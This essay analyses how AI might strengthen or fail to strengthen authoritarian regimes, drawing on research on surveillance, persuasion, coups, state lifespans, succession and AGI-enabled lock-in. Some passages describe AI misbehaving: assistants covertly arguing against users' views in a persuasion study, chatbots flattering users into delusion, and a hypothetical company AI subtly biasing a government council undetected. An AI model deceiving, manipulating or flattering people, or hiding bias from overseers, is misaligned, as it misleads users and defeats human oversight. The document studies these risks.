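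The study measures open unrest, and people can stop protesting without becoming any happier. Someone who expects a camera to identify her needs more people with her before she joins a protest. The police can use facial recognition to identify who was in the square, but if it also frightens people away, officials lose one way to judge how angry the public is. The government may thus learn more about known dissidents while becoming less certain how many other people agree with them.

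The companies that sold the technology benefited too. Within two years of winning a first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (48.6% more) than it otherwise would have. Many were for commercial customers, and the company was about three times as likely to begin exporting. This suggests that repression does not always stifle innovation, at least in technology that the police want to buy.

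Better information about individuals may also change how a government treats everyone else. The political scientist Xu Xu argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a ruler who cannot tell which citizens are dangerous has to keep the whole population reasonably content, while one who can identify his opponents may find it easier to arrest them. Xu compared Chinese counties as they adopted digital surveillance systems and found that surveillance increased security spending and arrests of political activists but reduced the provision of public goods. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites made concessions when repressing the majority was too difficult. Surveillance lets them repress a small minority instead.

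### Persuading people instead of watching them

A government could also use AI to change people's minds, which would leave them with less discontent to hide. In 2024 this looked like a modest threat. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) reviewed the available trials and concluded that AI could produce persuasive material cheaply, but that the material was roughly as persuasive as what people write.

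AI has since become more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI system, and rate it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

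AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A government with a weak case could therefore still persuade people if it made many claims.

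When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These participants had agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics, which people seldom do with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant to use for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, some participants' assistants began arguing against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved them by 0.36. Votes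 on a hypothetical ballot proposal shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Opportunities to persuade were rare, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen a topic related to jobs and money and had added features to encourage economic discussion. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Those who did shifted their views by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than after an open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

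Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a persuader has to keep renewing the effect, and Velez and colleagues' results suggest that this is hard to do in secret. A dictatorship could get around some of these obstacles by making conversations with a state chatbot compulsory at school or work, banning competing products, and jailing researchers who tested the chatbot's answers for bias.

But compulsion would bring back the problem of false praise. Participants in both experiments had little to fear from answering honestly. A citizen who suspects that the chatbot reports to the police will agree with it whatever she believes. A government could easily mistake this obedience for persuasion, and the campaign would then appear to work best where people were most afraid.

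### Models trained on frightened people

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) makes a similar argument, predicting that AI will weaken autocracies by reinforcing their ideologies and fantasies. Machine learning finds patterns in records of what people have said and done. If fear and censorship have left gaps in those records, a model trained on them will have the same gaps, and it may look more objective than the officials it replaces.

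Suppose 60% of a country opposes a policy but only one opponent in six dares to say so. Opposition then appears in 10% of the records. A model trained on those records will estimate opposition at 10%, and it will pass any test that uses records from the same source, because those records miss the same hidden opposition. More data makes the ruler more confident in this wrong estimate. With a million records, the margin of error falls below a tenth of a percentage point, even though the estimate is 50 points too low.

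Democracies also use biased models, but Farrell and colleagues argue that democracies have more ways to discover the bias. A group harmed by a biased hiring system can protest and seek redress with some chance of success. Under a dictatorship, the same complaint may be dangerous, and rulers may never hear of it.

The evidence for this argument is thin and mostly indirect. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts showed that censorship of training text affects language software. They trained one version of the software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on the uncensored Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two versions associated different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and freedom. They did not examine whether this led officials to make worse decisions.

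CyberPeace, a cybersecurity organisation, describes 2026 research by Chandra and colleagues on "delusional spiraling", in which a user shares a half-formed belief, the chatbot agrees, and the user comes back more convinced. One man with no history of mental illness came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in an artificial reality. This does not test Farrell and colleagues' claim, because a chatbot's flattery does not depend on fear or censored data. But it does show that a ruler who replaced courtiers with software could still be flattered. The engineers who train the software would still have careers to protect, and they may prefer a model that never contradicts the ruler.

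*AI-tocracy* also limits the argument. A camera can match a face to an identity photograph however frightened the person is. Estimating what that person thinks is much harder. Purchases, searches and private messages may reveal more than public statements, but people who know the state monitors them will start to censor them too.

### Reports from inside the government

Much of what misleads a ruler comes from his own officials. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine* sets out a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression lowers the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore values loyalty more than competence when choosing subordinates, and the people he chooses this way are more likely to lead him into a bad policy. Even a rational ruler can end up in an information bubble as a result.

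AI could break this cycle in places. A ruler with a capable AI adviser that reliably obeyed him would not have to choose between loyalty and competence. Machines could also measure some things without relying on anyone's report. For example, satellite images could have exposed the false harvest reports that worsened China's famine of 1959–61, if analysts had been free to report what they saw. A disloyal general would also find it hard to fake a count of trucks leaving a barracks.

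AI is therefore most likely to help with facts that a sensor can record, such as where a dissident went or how much grain is in a field. It is least likely to help a ruler learn what people would say if they were not afraid, and may make this harder by giving people more reason to hide their views. A regime could then become better at catching opponents and worse at noticing that its policies had failed. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, such a regime would survive because easy repression makes up for the ruler's ignorance. Its people would live with the failed policies for longer.

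A ruler who relied on AI for most of his information would also depend on whoever controlled the AI. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical future in which a US government council runs on one company's AI systems. The systems draft most proposals, evaluate options and control what information reaches the council's other members, while subtly favouring the company's interests. Less advanced models cannot detect the bias. A dictator in that position might know where every citizen is and still have no independent way to check what his advisers tell him.

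## How regimes and states have ended

The people best placed to deceive a ruler are also the most likely to remove him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left under the regime's own rules, such as through an election or a hereditary succession. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

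| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so the first row includes both Khrushchev's removal by party colleagues and the 1966 overthrow of Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah by officers. Coups remain the largest group by far even when dictators who lasted less than a year are excluded. But insiders sometimes act because crowds have made the ruler a liability, and a count that gives each exit only one label can't show that.

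Svolik traces coups to a dictator's promise to share power with the allies he needs, which no court will enforce. The allies can only threaten to overthrow him, and that threat is weak when he takes only a little of their power at a time. Suppose an ally's position is worth 10 to him and a failed coup would leave him with nothing. If the dictator takes a tenth of it, the ally still has 9, so a coup to win back the full 10 is worth joining only if its chance of success is above 90%. Once the ally is down to 5, a chance above 50% would be enough. By then, though, the dictator has grown stronger at the ally's expense, and the real chance may be much lower.

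A dictator who gets away with breaking the bargain with his allies several times becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whose allies can no longer threaten him. Few dictators get this far, but those who do tend to rule for a long time and lose power for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and Fidel Castro retired after ruling Cuba for half a century. Ruling councils that meet regularly under fixed rules make this status harder to achieve, because the allies find out sooner when the dictator breaks the bargain. A ruler with AI systems that could do his allies' work might become an established autocrat much faster than Stalin did.

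### Regimes with broad support last longer

A coup may replace only the ruler, or it may end the regime too. The end of an autocratic regime does not always bring democracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) catalogued every breakdown of an autocratic regime between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, including changes from one autocracy to another.

*Who Rules?* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) examines why some regimes last longer than others, covering more than 1,500 democratic and autocratic regimes in about 170 countries and colonies from 1789 to 2020. Experts on each country described the regime's support coalition, the groups that would substantially raise its risk of falling if they withdrew their support. Coalition size is the share of adults in those groups. It ranges from 1% or less, as when a regime depends on a handful of senior officers, to more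 than 30%. Coalition diversity is the number of groups in the coalition, out of a list of 14 that includes the military, business elites, religious groups and rural workers.

Regimes with larger or more diverse coalitions broke down less often. The predicted risk of breakdown in the following year is about two-thirds lower for the largest coalition in the data than for the smallest, and the gap between the most and least diverse coalitions is similar. The yearly risk is 10% for a coalition near the bottom tenth for size and 5% for one near the top tenth. If those risks stayed the same every year, 12% of regimes with the smaller coalition would survive for twenty years, compared with 36% of those with the larger one.

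Knutsen and colleagues suggest that a diverse coalition helps a regime survive because each group brings different resources. Business elites can lend money in an economic crisis, civil servants can monitor the provinces, and farm workers can hold counter-demonstrations. A group inside the coalition is also less likely to use its resources against the regime.

Larger coalitions went with fewer breakdowns through popular uprisings, but not with fewer coups. The estimates point towards more coups and more self-coups, in which a leader already in office overturns the rules to gain power, though neither estimate is statistically significant. More diverse coalitions went with fewer coups and self-coups, so it may be safer for a ruler to add a new kind of supporter than to add more of the same kind.

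These results are correlations, and Knutsen and colleagues do not claim to show cause and effect. Supporters may desert a regime because they can see it is about to fall. To reduce this problem, the researchers measured coalitions three and ten years before the outcome, and even in the regime's first year. The links weakened but did not disappear.

Hindsight bias is harder to rule out, because an expert who knows that a revolution ended a regime may conclude that the regime's support must have been narrow. The pattern would then appear in the data even if it were not real. The results are also much clearer for autocracies than for democracies, where the main estimates are not statistically significant.

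This finding is hard to apply to a ruler who relies on AI. His coalition of human supporters could be tiny, and in these data regimes with small coalitions tend to be short-lived. But every regime that Knutsen and colleagues studied had to get its money, information and armed force from people. If regimes with small coalitions fall because they lack these resources, a ruler who could get them from AI might not be weakened by having few supporters. But if they fall because excluded groups rebel, he would still have to deal with everyone he left out.

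### Whether states weaken with age

States usually outlast regimes, but they end too. Researchers who study lifespans use the hazard rate, which is the chance that something that has survived so far will end in the next year. If a state has a constant hazard rate of 0.5%, its chance of lasting t years is:

0.995ᵗ

If a state has a constant 0.5% risk of ending each year, its chance of surviving falls to one-half after about 139 years and below 1% after a thousand. Any constant risk above zero makes an eventual end practically certain, so we can infer little about how long the next empire will last from the fact that old ones have ended.

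A regime could avoid eventual collapse only if its risk of falling kept shrinking towards zero. In terms of hazard rates, lock-in means that this risk has fallen to almost nothing and stays there. For example, a regime with a 5% chance of falling in its first decade, 2.5% in its second, 1.25% in its third, and so on would have about a 90% chance of never falling.

An early study by Samuel Arbesman found that the risk of ending was roughly constant for 42 ancient empires, so an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. But in *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The study covered 324 states, and the pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable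 to collapse*. In humans, the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years. Because the risk for states levels off, a few can survive much longer than usual.

Two hypothetical groups of states show what difference a rising risk makes. In one, the yearly risk is always 0.5%. In the other, it climbs steadily from 0.1% at founding to 0.9% at age 200, then stays there.

| | Constant risk | Rising risk |
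|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new state ends within 50 years | 22% | 10% |
| Chance that a new state lasts 200 years | 37% | 37% |
| Chance that a 200-year-old state ends within 50 years | 22% | 36% |

The two groups cannot be told apart by the number of states that lasted 200 years alone, so Scheffer and colleagues needed the full distribution of lifespans to detect the rise.

Their result depends on what counts as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the data behind it. Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophic risk, compiled the generally accepted start and end dates of more than 440 states, but the historians who proposed those dates did not share a definition of an ending. Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an ending, and so can a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. In the terms used so far, many of these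 events are regime breakdowns rather than state collapses. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the data, warns that the main version does not separate a catastrophic collapse from a change of ruling elite. A stricter version counts only states that lost their independence for more than 25 years.

Dates can be uncertain even for well-known states. Crusaders captured Constantinople in 1204 and divided up its empire, but most historians date the end of the Byzantine state to the Ottoman conquest of 1453. Kemp left out 30 cases, including the Maya and the Indus Valley civilisation, because it was unclear whether they were states or when they began and ended. States that lasted only a few years are also the most likely to have left no record. If many are missing, young states were more likely to end than they appear, and the risk of ending rose less with age than it seems.

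Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database, Seshat, produced a similar curve for 291 historical societies. This confirmation is weaker than it looks because Kemp used Seshat as one of his sources. The evidence for ageing in states is still better than earlier evidence, but the figure of two centuries is approximate and comes from farming societies whose rulers sent orders by horse or ship.

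### Why states might become fragile

Droughts, invasions and coups bring down states, but the same state may survive one drought and fall in the next. Scheffer and colleagues therefore looked for causes that weaken a state slowly. They list environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality, and institutions that extract wealth from the many for the few. Researchers cannot tell which of these was responsible just from how long states lasted. Most theories of collapse concentrate on one or two.

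In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter explains collapse through diminishing returns on complexity. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, canals and laws, all of which cost something to maintain, and the most useful additions tend to come first. Suppose each new canal costs 40 a year to maintain, and the first adds 100 to the value of the harvest, the second 60 and the third 30. The third canal loses money, but farmers may already depend on it. When a new problem arrives, the state has few cheap solutions left and little money to spare. Tainter's main example is Rome, where plunder at first paid for conquest. Later emperors had long borders to defend and no rich neighbours left to plunder, and they paid their armies with coins that contained less and less silver.

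In this theory, collapse can be a sensible way to save money, since people stop supporting institutions that cost more than they provide. The theory's weakness is that nobody has a good measure of a society's complexity or the return on it, so it is easy to look back at a state that fell and conclude that its returns must have been diminishing. New technology or a new source of energy can also raise returns again.

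Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, puts more weight on conflict among the powerful. He uses the term "elite overproduction" for when a society has more people who expect wealth and high office than it has positions for them. If 120 people compete for 100 senior posts, 20 are disappointed. If there are later 110 posts but 200 candidates, 90 are disappointed. Because these people have money, education and followers, they are far more dangerous to a government than the same number of poor peasants.

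*Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023), which Turchin co-wrote, describes two other pressures that build up alongside this one: living standards fall for most people, and the state runs short of money and authority. Population growth and unequal wealth feed all three pressures, because cheap labour makes employers richer and more families then compete for status. A drought or an assassination can then set off a crisis that a more united society would have survived.

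The theory can explain why similar shocks had different results. Between 1789 and 1870, France went through several revolutions while England, in much the same climate, had unrest and reform. Hoyer and colleagues attribute the difference to lower pressures in England and a more capable state. But their collection of more than 150 past crises includes civil wars, the killing of elites, complete collapses, and peaceful reforms that gave more people a say. The three pressures may help predict when a society will be in trouble, but they do not determine how the trouble ends.

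*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation based on similar ideas, which suggests that how a state ends depends on its size. In the simulation, internal crises destroyed 30% of states, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. But the largest empires all collapsed from within, because they had few rivals strong enough to invade them. The simulation assumes that competition for elite positions causes collapse, so it cannot confirm that theory. It does show how a state could grow too strong for its rivals to conquer and still collapse.

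Many historians distrust this approach. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) surveys 127 works in the field that Turchin founded. It describes objections that the field's models leave out chance and local context, and that researchers may not be able to measure the key variables consistently across societies. It also finds that researchers apply the theory to new cases much more often than they test it. Turchin predicted in 2010 that the United States and western Europe would become less stable over the following decade, and later judged the forecast correct, but one successful forecast is not enough to establish a theory of history.

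An error in a different study shows how much a result can depend on how the data are coded. In 2019 several of the people who built Seshat reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods had appeared only after societies became complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues then showed that most of the relevant data were missing, and that the study had treated the gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. When they used only the observed data, the result reversed. The paper was retracted in 2021. Evidence about inequality or elite competition in ancient states has similar gaps.

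### How a strong state could fall suddenly

Some states fell apart soon after their greatest displays of strength, which slow decline does not explain. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) proposes a mechanism. In its model, factions contribute to a common pool and receive shares according to their political power. Richer factions gain more power and therefore larger shares, so inequality grows for as long as everyone cooperates. A faction can also rebel and leave. It suffers a loss by doing so, but it no longer has to accept its share, and its political standing rises.

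A simplified example shows how the danger builds up unnoticed. Ten factions each put 10 into a shared pool, and a faction that leaves keeps only 6 of its 10. At first the leading faction takes 28 and the other nine receive 8 each. If one of the nine leaves, the pool falls to 90, and dividing it in the same proportions gives the remaining eight about 7.8 each, which is still more than the 6 they would keep by leaving.

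Years later the leader takes 45.1, and the others receive 6.1 each. The state looks as united as before, and its leader is much richer. Then one faction leaves over a minor quarrel. The remaining factions' shares fall to about 5.8, less than the 6 they could each keep by leaving, so they all leave.

The mechanism resembles Kuran's account of revolutions, in which one more protester can set off a cascade. But Kuran's protesters hide what they think, whereas these factions may have no wish to leave until someone else does, in which case even a perfect surveillance system would find no plot. The obvious way for the leader to prevent departures would be to take less.

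Lawson and Oak illustrate the model with Alexander the Great's empire, which split up after his death in 323 BC, and with the Mongol and early Arab empires. They acknowledge that they chose examples to fit, and they did not test the model against data. Hindsight also makes the pattern look stronger, because an empire's power by definition peaks just before it begins to decline, so every fallen empire "collapsed after its peak". A fair test would have to include strong and unequal states that did not collapse.

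The model also partly assumes its conclusion. Lawson and Oak assume that a faction gains political standing by rebelling, and they acknowledge that this amounts to assuming there can be no ultimate winner. The assumption was reasonable for medieval barons, who had their own castles and soldiers, but it would not hold for a faction whose electricity, weapons and income all came from systems the leader could switch off.

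### Kemp's theory of Goliaths

Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* draws on his data on state lifespans and tries to explain the rise and fall of dominating states. He calls them Goliaths because they are large and violent but easier to bring down than they look. Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* describes the three conditions that Kemp thinks produce them.

Kemp identifies three conditions that help rulers concentrate power. The first is lootable resources, which rulers can see, seize and store. Grain is the classic example, because it ripens at a predictable time and keeps for months. The second is weapons that a few people can monopolise. Bronze weapons, unlike flint blades, needed scarce metals and skilled smiths, so a chief who controlled the supply could reserve them for his own men. The third is "caged land", which people cannot easily leave. Egyptian farmers, for example, had desert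 on both sides. Kemp's present-day examples include data as a resource, autonomous drones as weapons, and national borders backed by mass surveillance. He warns that they could lead to a "Silicon Goliath", a state that uses algorithms to crush freedom.

These conditions explain how a few people can dominate the rest, but not why they lose control. Kemp attributes this to inequality. In his account, elites compete for status by taking more from everyone else and fighting wars for prestige. Society becomes divided and its leaders care mainly about holding on to power, until a rebellion or natural disaster occurs that they cannot manage. Kemp also argues that collapse was often good for ordinary people.

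Kemp's evidence for the early stages comes from archaeology. Çatalhöyük, a large settlement in what is now Turkey, had houses of similar size and no fortifications for about a thousand years. House sizes then began to diverge. Economists estimate that the settlement's Gini coefficient doubled within three centuries, and people had abandoned the site a few centuries later. Wismayer reports that in almost every case Kemp studied, signs of inequality increased before the decline, including richer graves for the elite, larger monuments, and big communal pots that suggest feasting.

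These are indirect measures, and each has other possible explanations. A great monument may show that a king exploited his subjects, or that they were prosperous and devout. The delay is also too long for the warning to be of much use. If inequality rises for three hundred years before a town empties, many other things will have changed as well. Above all, studying only societies that collapsed cannot show how often rising inequality leads to collapse. If most societies became more unequal over time, most of those that collapsed would have become more unequal first, even if inequality did them no harm.

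Harff's study of mass killing avoided this problem by comparing crises that led to genocide with crises that did not. Research on collapse needs a similar comparison between unequal states that fell and equally unequal ones that survived. Knutsen and colleagues come closer, because their data include years in which regimes survived. They find that regimes backed by narrow coalitions are fragile, which gives Kemp's argument some support, but who backs a regime is not the same as how wealth is divided.

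### Why concentration might not correct itself

Kemp, Turchin, and Lawson and Oak all expect concentrated power to undermine itself eventually. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In this model, families or groups compete for a prize, such as public money, by accumulating power in the form of connections, campaign funds or weapons. Power is costly to build and fades without upkeep. If x is each group's power and N the number of groups, the chance that group i wins is:

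Pᵢ = e^(λxᵢ) / (e^(λx₁) + … + e^(λx_N))

Here λ (lambda) measures how far power, rather than luck or law, decides the outcome. It follows that the benefit a group gets from a little more power is λP(1 − P). This is greatest when the group has an even chance of winning and very small when it is almost sure to lose. Setting λ to 1 gives these values:

| Group | Chance of winning | Benefit of extra power |
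|---|---|---|
| Each of 2 equal groups | 50% | 0.25 |
| Each of 10 equal groups | 10% | 0.09 |
| Each of 100 equal groups | 1% | 0.01 |
| The leader of 100 groups | 50% | 0.25 |
| Each of the leader's 99 rivals | 0.5% | 0.005 |

Suppose that maintaining power takes effort equivalent to 0.05 on the same scale. Ten equal groups will all keep up the effort, so none of them gets ahead. With a hundred equal groups, the effort isn't worthwhile for any of them. But if one of the hundred somehow reaches an even chance of winning, the effort becomes worthwhile for that group, while its rivals have even less reason to resist than before. The leader keeps growing until it has about a 95% chance of winning.

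Papazyan proves a general version of this result. Equality can be stable in a small society, but beyond some number of competitors only dictatorships and narrow oligarchies are stable. The sociologist Robert Michels similarly claimed in 1911 that every large organisation ends up controlled by a few people. Michels blamed the need for bureaucracy, whereas in Papazyan's model power concentrates because most competitors give up. Power sustains itself in this model even if gaining more of it is no easier for strong groups than for weak ones.

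The result applies when nothing checks the competition, and Papazyan does not test it against historical data. Large societies have sometimes become more equal, as England and Wales did in the late nineteenth century while their population grew. The model leaves out checks such as votes, taxes and unions, so these cases do not refute it, but it also cannot predict what will happen in a country that has those checks.

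The model also allows losers only to compete for the prize or stop competing. They cannot destroy it, set up their own state or invite a foreign army. In Lawson and Oak's model, by contrast, leaving is always possible and always improves a faction's standing. Most of the disagreement about whether concentration corrects itself comes from these two assumptions. Both situations existed under past rulers. Peasants in a river valley had little choice but to submit, while a governor on the frontier could break away with his province.

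The historical record can also fit both views, because a ruler or state may fall without power becoming less concentrated. Of the 205 dictators whom insiders removed, many were replaced by one of those insiders, as Nkrumah was by a military government. On a larger scale, Kemp finds that new Goliaths kept appearing after the old ones collapsed, usually with stronger bureaucracies.

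## Whether AI could prevent the fall of a regime

A ruler with obedient machines and good surveillance would have less to fear from coups and uprisings, which removed most of the dictators in Svolik's count. But he would still grow old, a stronger state could still conquer his, and his economy could decline until he could no longer maintain the machines. To make a regime permanent, AI would have to deal with these causes of collapse too, without creating new ones.

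### How monarchies handled succession

A ruler who names an heir gives that person a reason to want him dead, which political scientists call the crown-prince problem. If he names no one, his supporters can't count on anyone to reward their loyalty after he dies. They start preparing for a succession struggle while he is still in power, and may try to seize power before he dies.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, eases both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, and the heir is usually young enough to wait. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tested this argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It compared primogeniture with election, in which the elite usually chose a member of the royal family, and with agnatic seniority, under which the ruler's eldest brother inherits.

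| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

The deposed include monarchs whom domestic opponents murdered or forced to abdicate, and those who died in civil wars. The yearly risk of being deposed, calculated as depositions divided by total years of rule, was about 0.7% under primogeniture, 4% under election and 6% under brother succession.

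Secure kings may have found it easier to impose primogeniture, in which case the rule would be a sign of strength rather than a cause of it. To reduce this problem, Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same state. The risk of deposition was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. But only 12 states changed their succession rule, and a king may have changed it when he was unusually strong. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* describes a later book on 27 monarchies, which also links primogeniture to fewer civil wars at succession.

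States with primogeniture lasted longer too. All 11 states that never used it had lost their independence by the end of the period, nine of them to foreign invaders. Of the 19 that always used it, ten survived and only Mallorca fell to conquest. For the first two or three centuries, though, primogeniture seems to have made foreign enemies more likely to depose a monarch, perhaps because it put inexperienced or inept heirs on the throne.

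AI could partly make up for an heir's weakness by supplying competent advisers and generals. It would not make the heir more patient, though, and might make him less so. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI research could greatly extend healthy lifespans. A prince whose father might live to 150 has a much stronger motive for a coup than one who expects to inherit at forty.

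### How a ruler's aims could outlast him

A ruler might avoid the problem by leaving power to machines that carry out his wishes. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work people can, would make this technically feasible. They think an institution run by such systems could pursue a fixed set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

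They argue that human institutions drift because each generation learns its founders' aims imperfectly and has aims of its own. A computer could store a ruler's aims in far more detail, for example as an AI system trained to judge what the ruler would have wanted, and could copy that record exactly. AI systems would then have to apply those aims to situations the ruler never foresaw. If a system's aims shifted as it learned, others could compare it with the stored original and restore it. AI systems would also have to suppress rebellions and keep copies of the record in many places, so that no single disaster could destroy them all.

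Digital error correction makes the storage step easy to believe. Suppose each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of corruption each year, and a computer compares the copies annually and repairs any that differ from the majority. The chance that most copies are corrupt in a given year is about one in 3,400 with three copies, one in 100,000 with five, and one in 80 million with nine.

The calculation fails if the copies share a fault. Error correction preserves whatever the ruler stored, including a poor description of his aims or a hidden flaw in the AI that interprets them. The argument therefore assumes that developers can solve the alignment problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims they intend. A ruler can correct a system that misunderstands him only while he is alive. If he orders it to keep his grandchildren in power and they go to war with each other after his death,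 the system has to decide which of them he would have backed.

Finnveden and his co-authors also assume that the institution starts with overwhelming economic and military power. They explain how a dominant regime could last, not how anyone could become dominant.

The writer Holden Karnofsky had earlier used the possibility of lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case, called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy", and noted that it rested partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* is far more thorough, but it is still an argument about what engineers could build. The claim that a regime could keep such a system working for a million years goes far beyond any experience with software.

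### Why rivals have limited tyrannies

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether it was inevitable or just lucky that totalitarian states did not last long. In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005), he observes that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies after less than thirteen years, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a totalitarian state therefore has to choose successors who will keep the system going.

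Rival states make it harder for a totalitarian state to keep its future leaders committed to the system. To keep up with its rivals, it has to expose those leaders to foreign ideas and to evidence that people elsewhere live better, which may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan concludes that the main technological danger is anything that solves this succession problem, and that the main political danger is movement towards a world government. A world state would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders with few drawbacks.

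On Econlib in 2008, Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses a highly simplified calculation to estimate the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1%. These figures are closer to guesses than measurements, and Caplan's predates modern AI.

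AI would ease Caplan's dilemma even if rival states survived. A regime could have AI systems study foreign technology while its future leaders stayed at home. It could also leave power to an AI system trained to pursue the ruler's aims. If the training worked, the system would be less likely than a human heir to abandon those aims.

A world state could still break up from within, as the largest empires all did in the simulation of ancient states described earlier. But its people could not flee abroad, and rebels could not get foreign money or weapons.

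### Whether one country could outgrow the others

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how a country might gain the position of a world state without conquering anyone. Economies have grown at roughly steady percentage rates, and if two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. If AI could do all mental and physical work, a country could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy expanded, so the larger country would grow faster and pull further ahead.

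A simplified example with constant growth rates shows how long a lead would have to last. Suppose a leading country grows at a yearly rate g and the rest of the world at r. Each year, the ratio of its output to everyone else's rises by a factor of:

(1 + g) / (1 + r)

The United States produces about 25% of world output, or one-third as much as the rest of the world combined. To reach 90%, it would have to produce nine times as much as the rest of the world, a 27-fold increase in that ratio.

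| Growth of the leader | Growth of the rest | Time to go from 25% to 50% | Time to go from 25% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 113 years | 338 years |
| 30% | 10% | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 100% | 30% | 2.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 100% | 90% | 21 years | 64 years |

At today's growth rates, a leader growing one percentage point faster than others would have to keep that advantage for centuries. If it doubled its output every year while others grew 30%, it would need less than eight years. In the last row, the leader still doubles its output every year, but the others copy its technology and nearly keep pace, so it would have to keep its lead for decades.

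Forethought regards this copying as the strongest objection. Countries that were behind have often grown faster than leaders because they could adopt inventions instead of making them. A leader could try to stop the copying, but its companies would want to sell abroad, and foreign engineers could take apart any robot or chip they bought. Other countries also have many of the factories and workers that AI would need, so new machines might be made all over the world. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would largely stop once AI systems did all the research, since no human employee would have secrets to sell. This might protect research methods, but foreign engineers could still take apart robots.

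Trade is another obstacle. If the countries left behind trade with one another, they form a larger economy than the leader's and can outgrow it, so Forethought thinks the leader would need more than half of world output before cutting itself off. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. But a bloc that cuts off the rest of the world sets a precedent, because just over half of its members could later do the same to the others. A single government could more easily prevent such a split.

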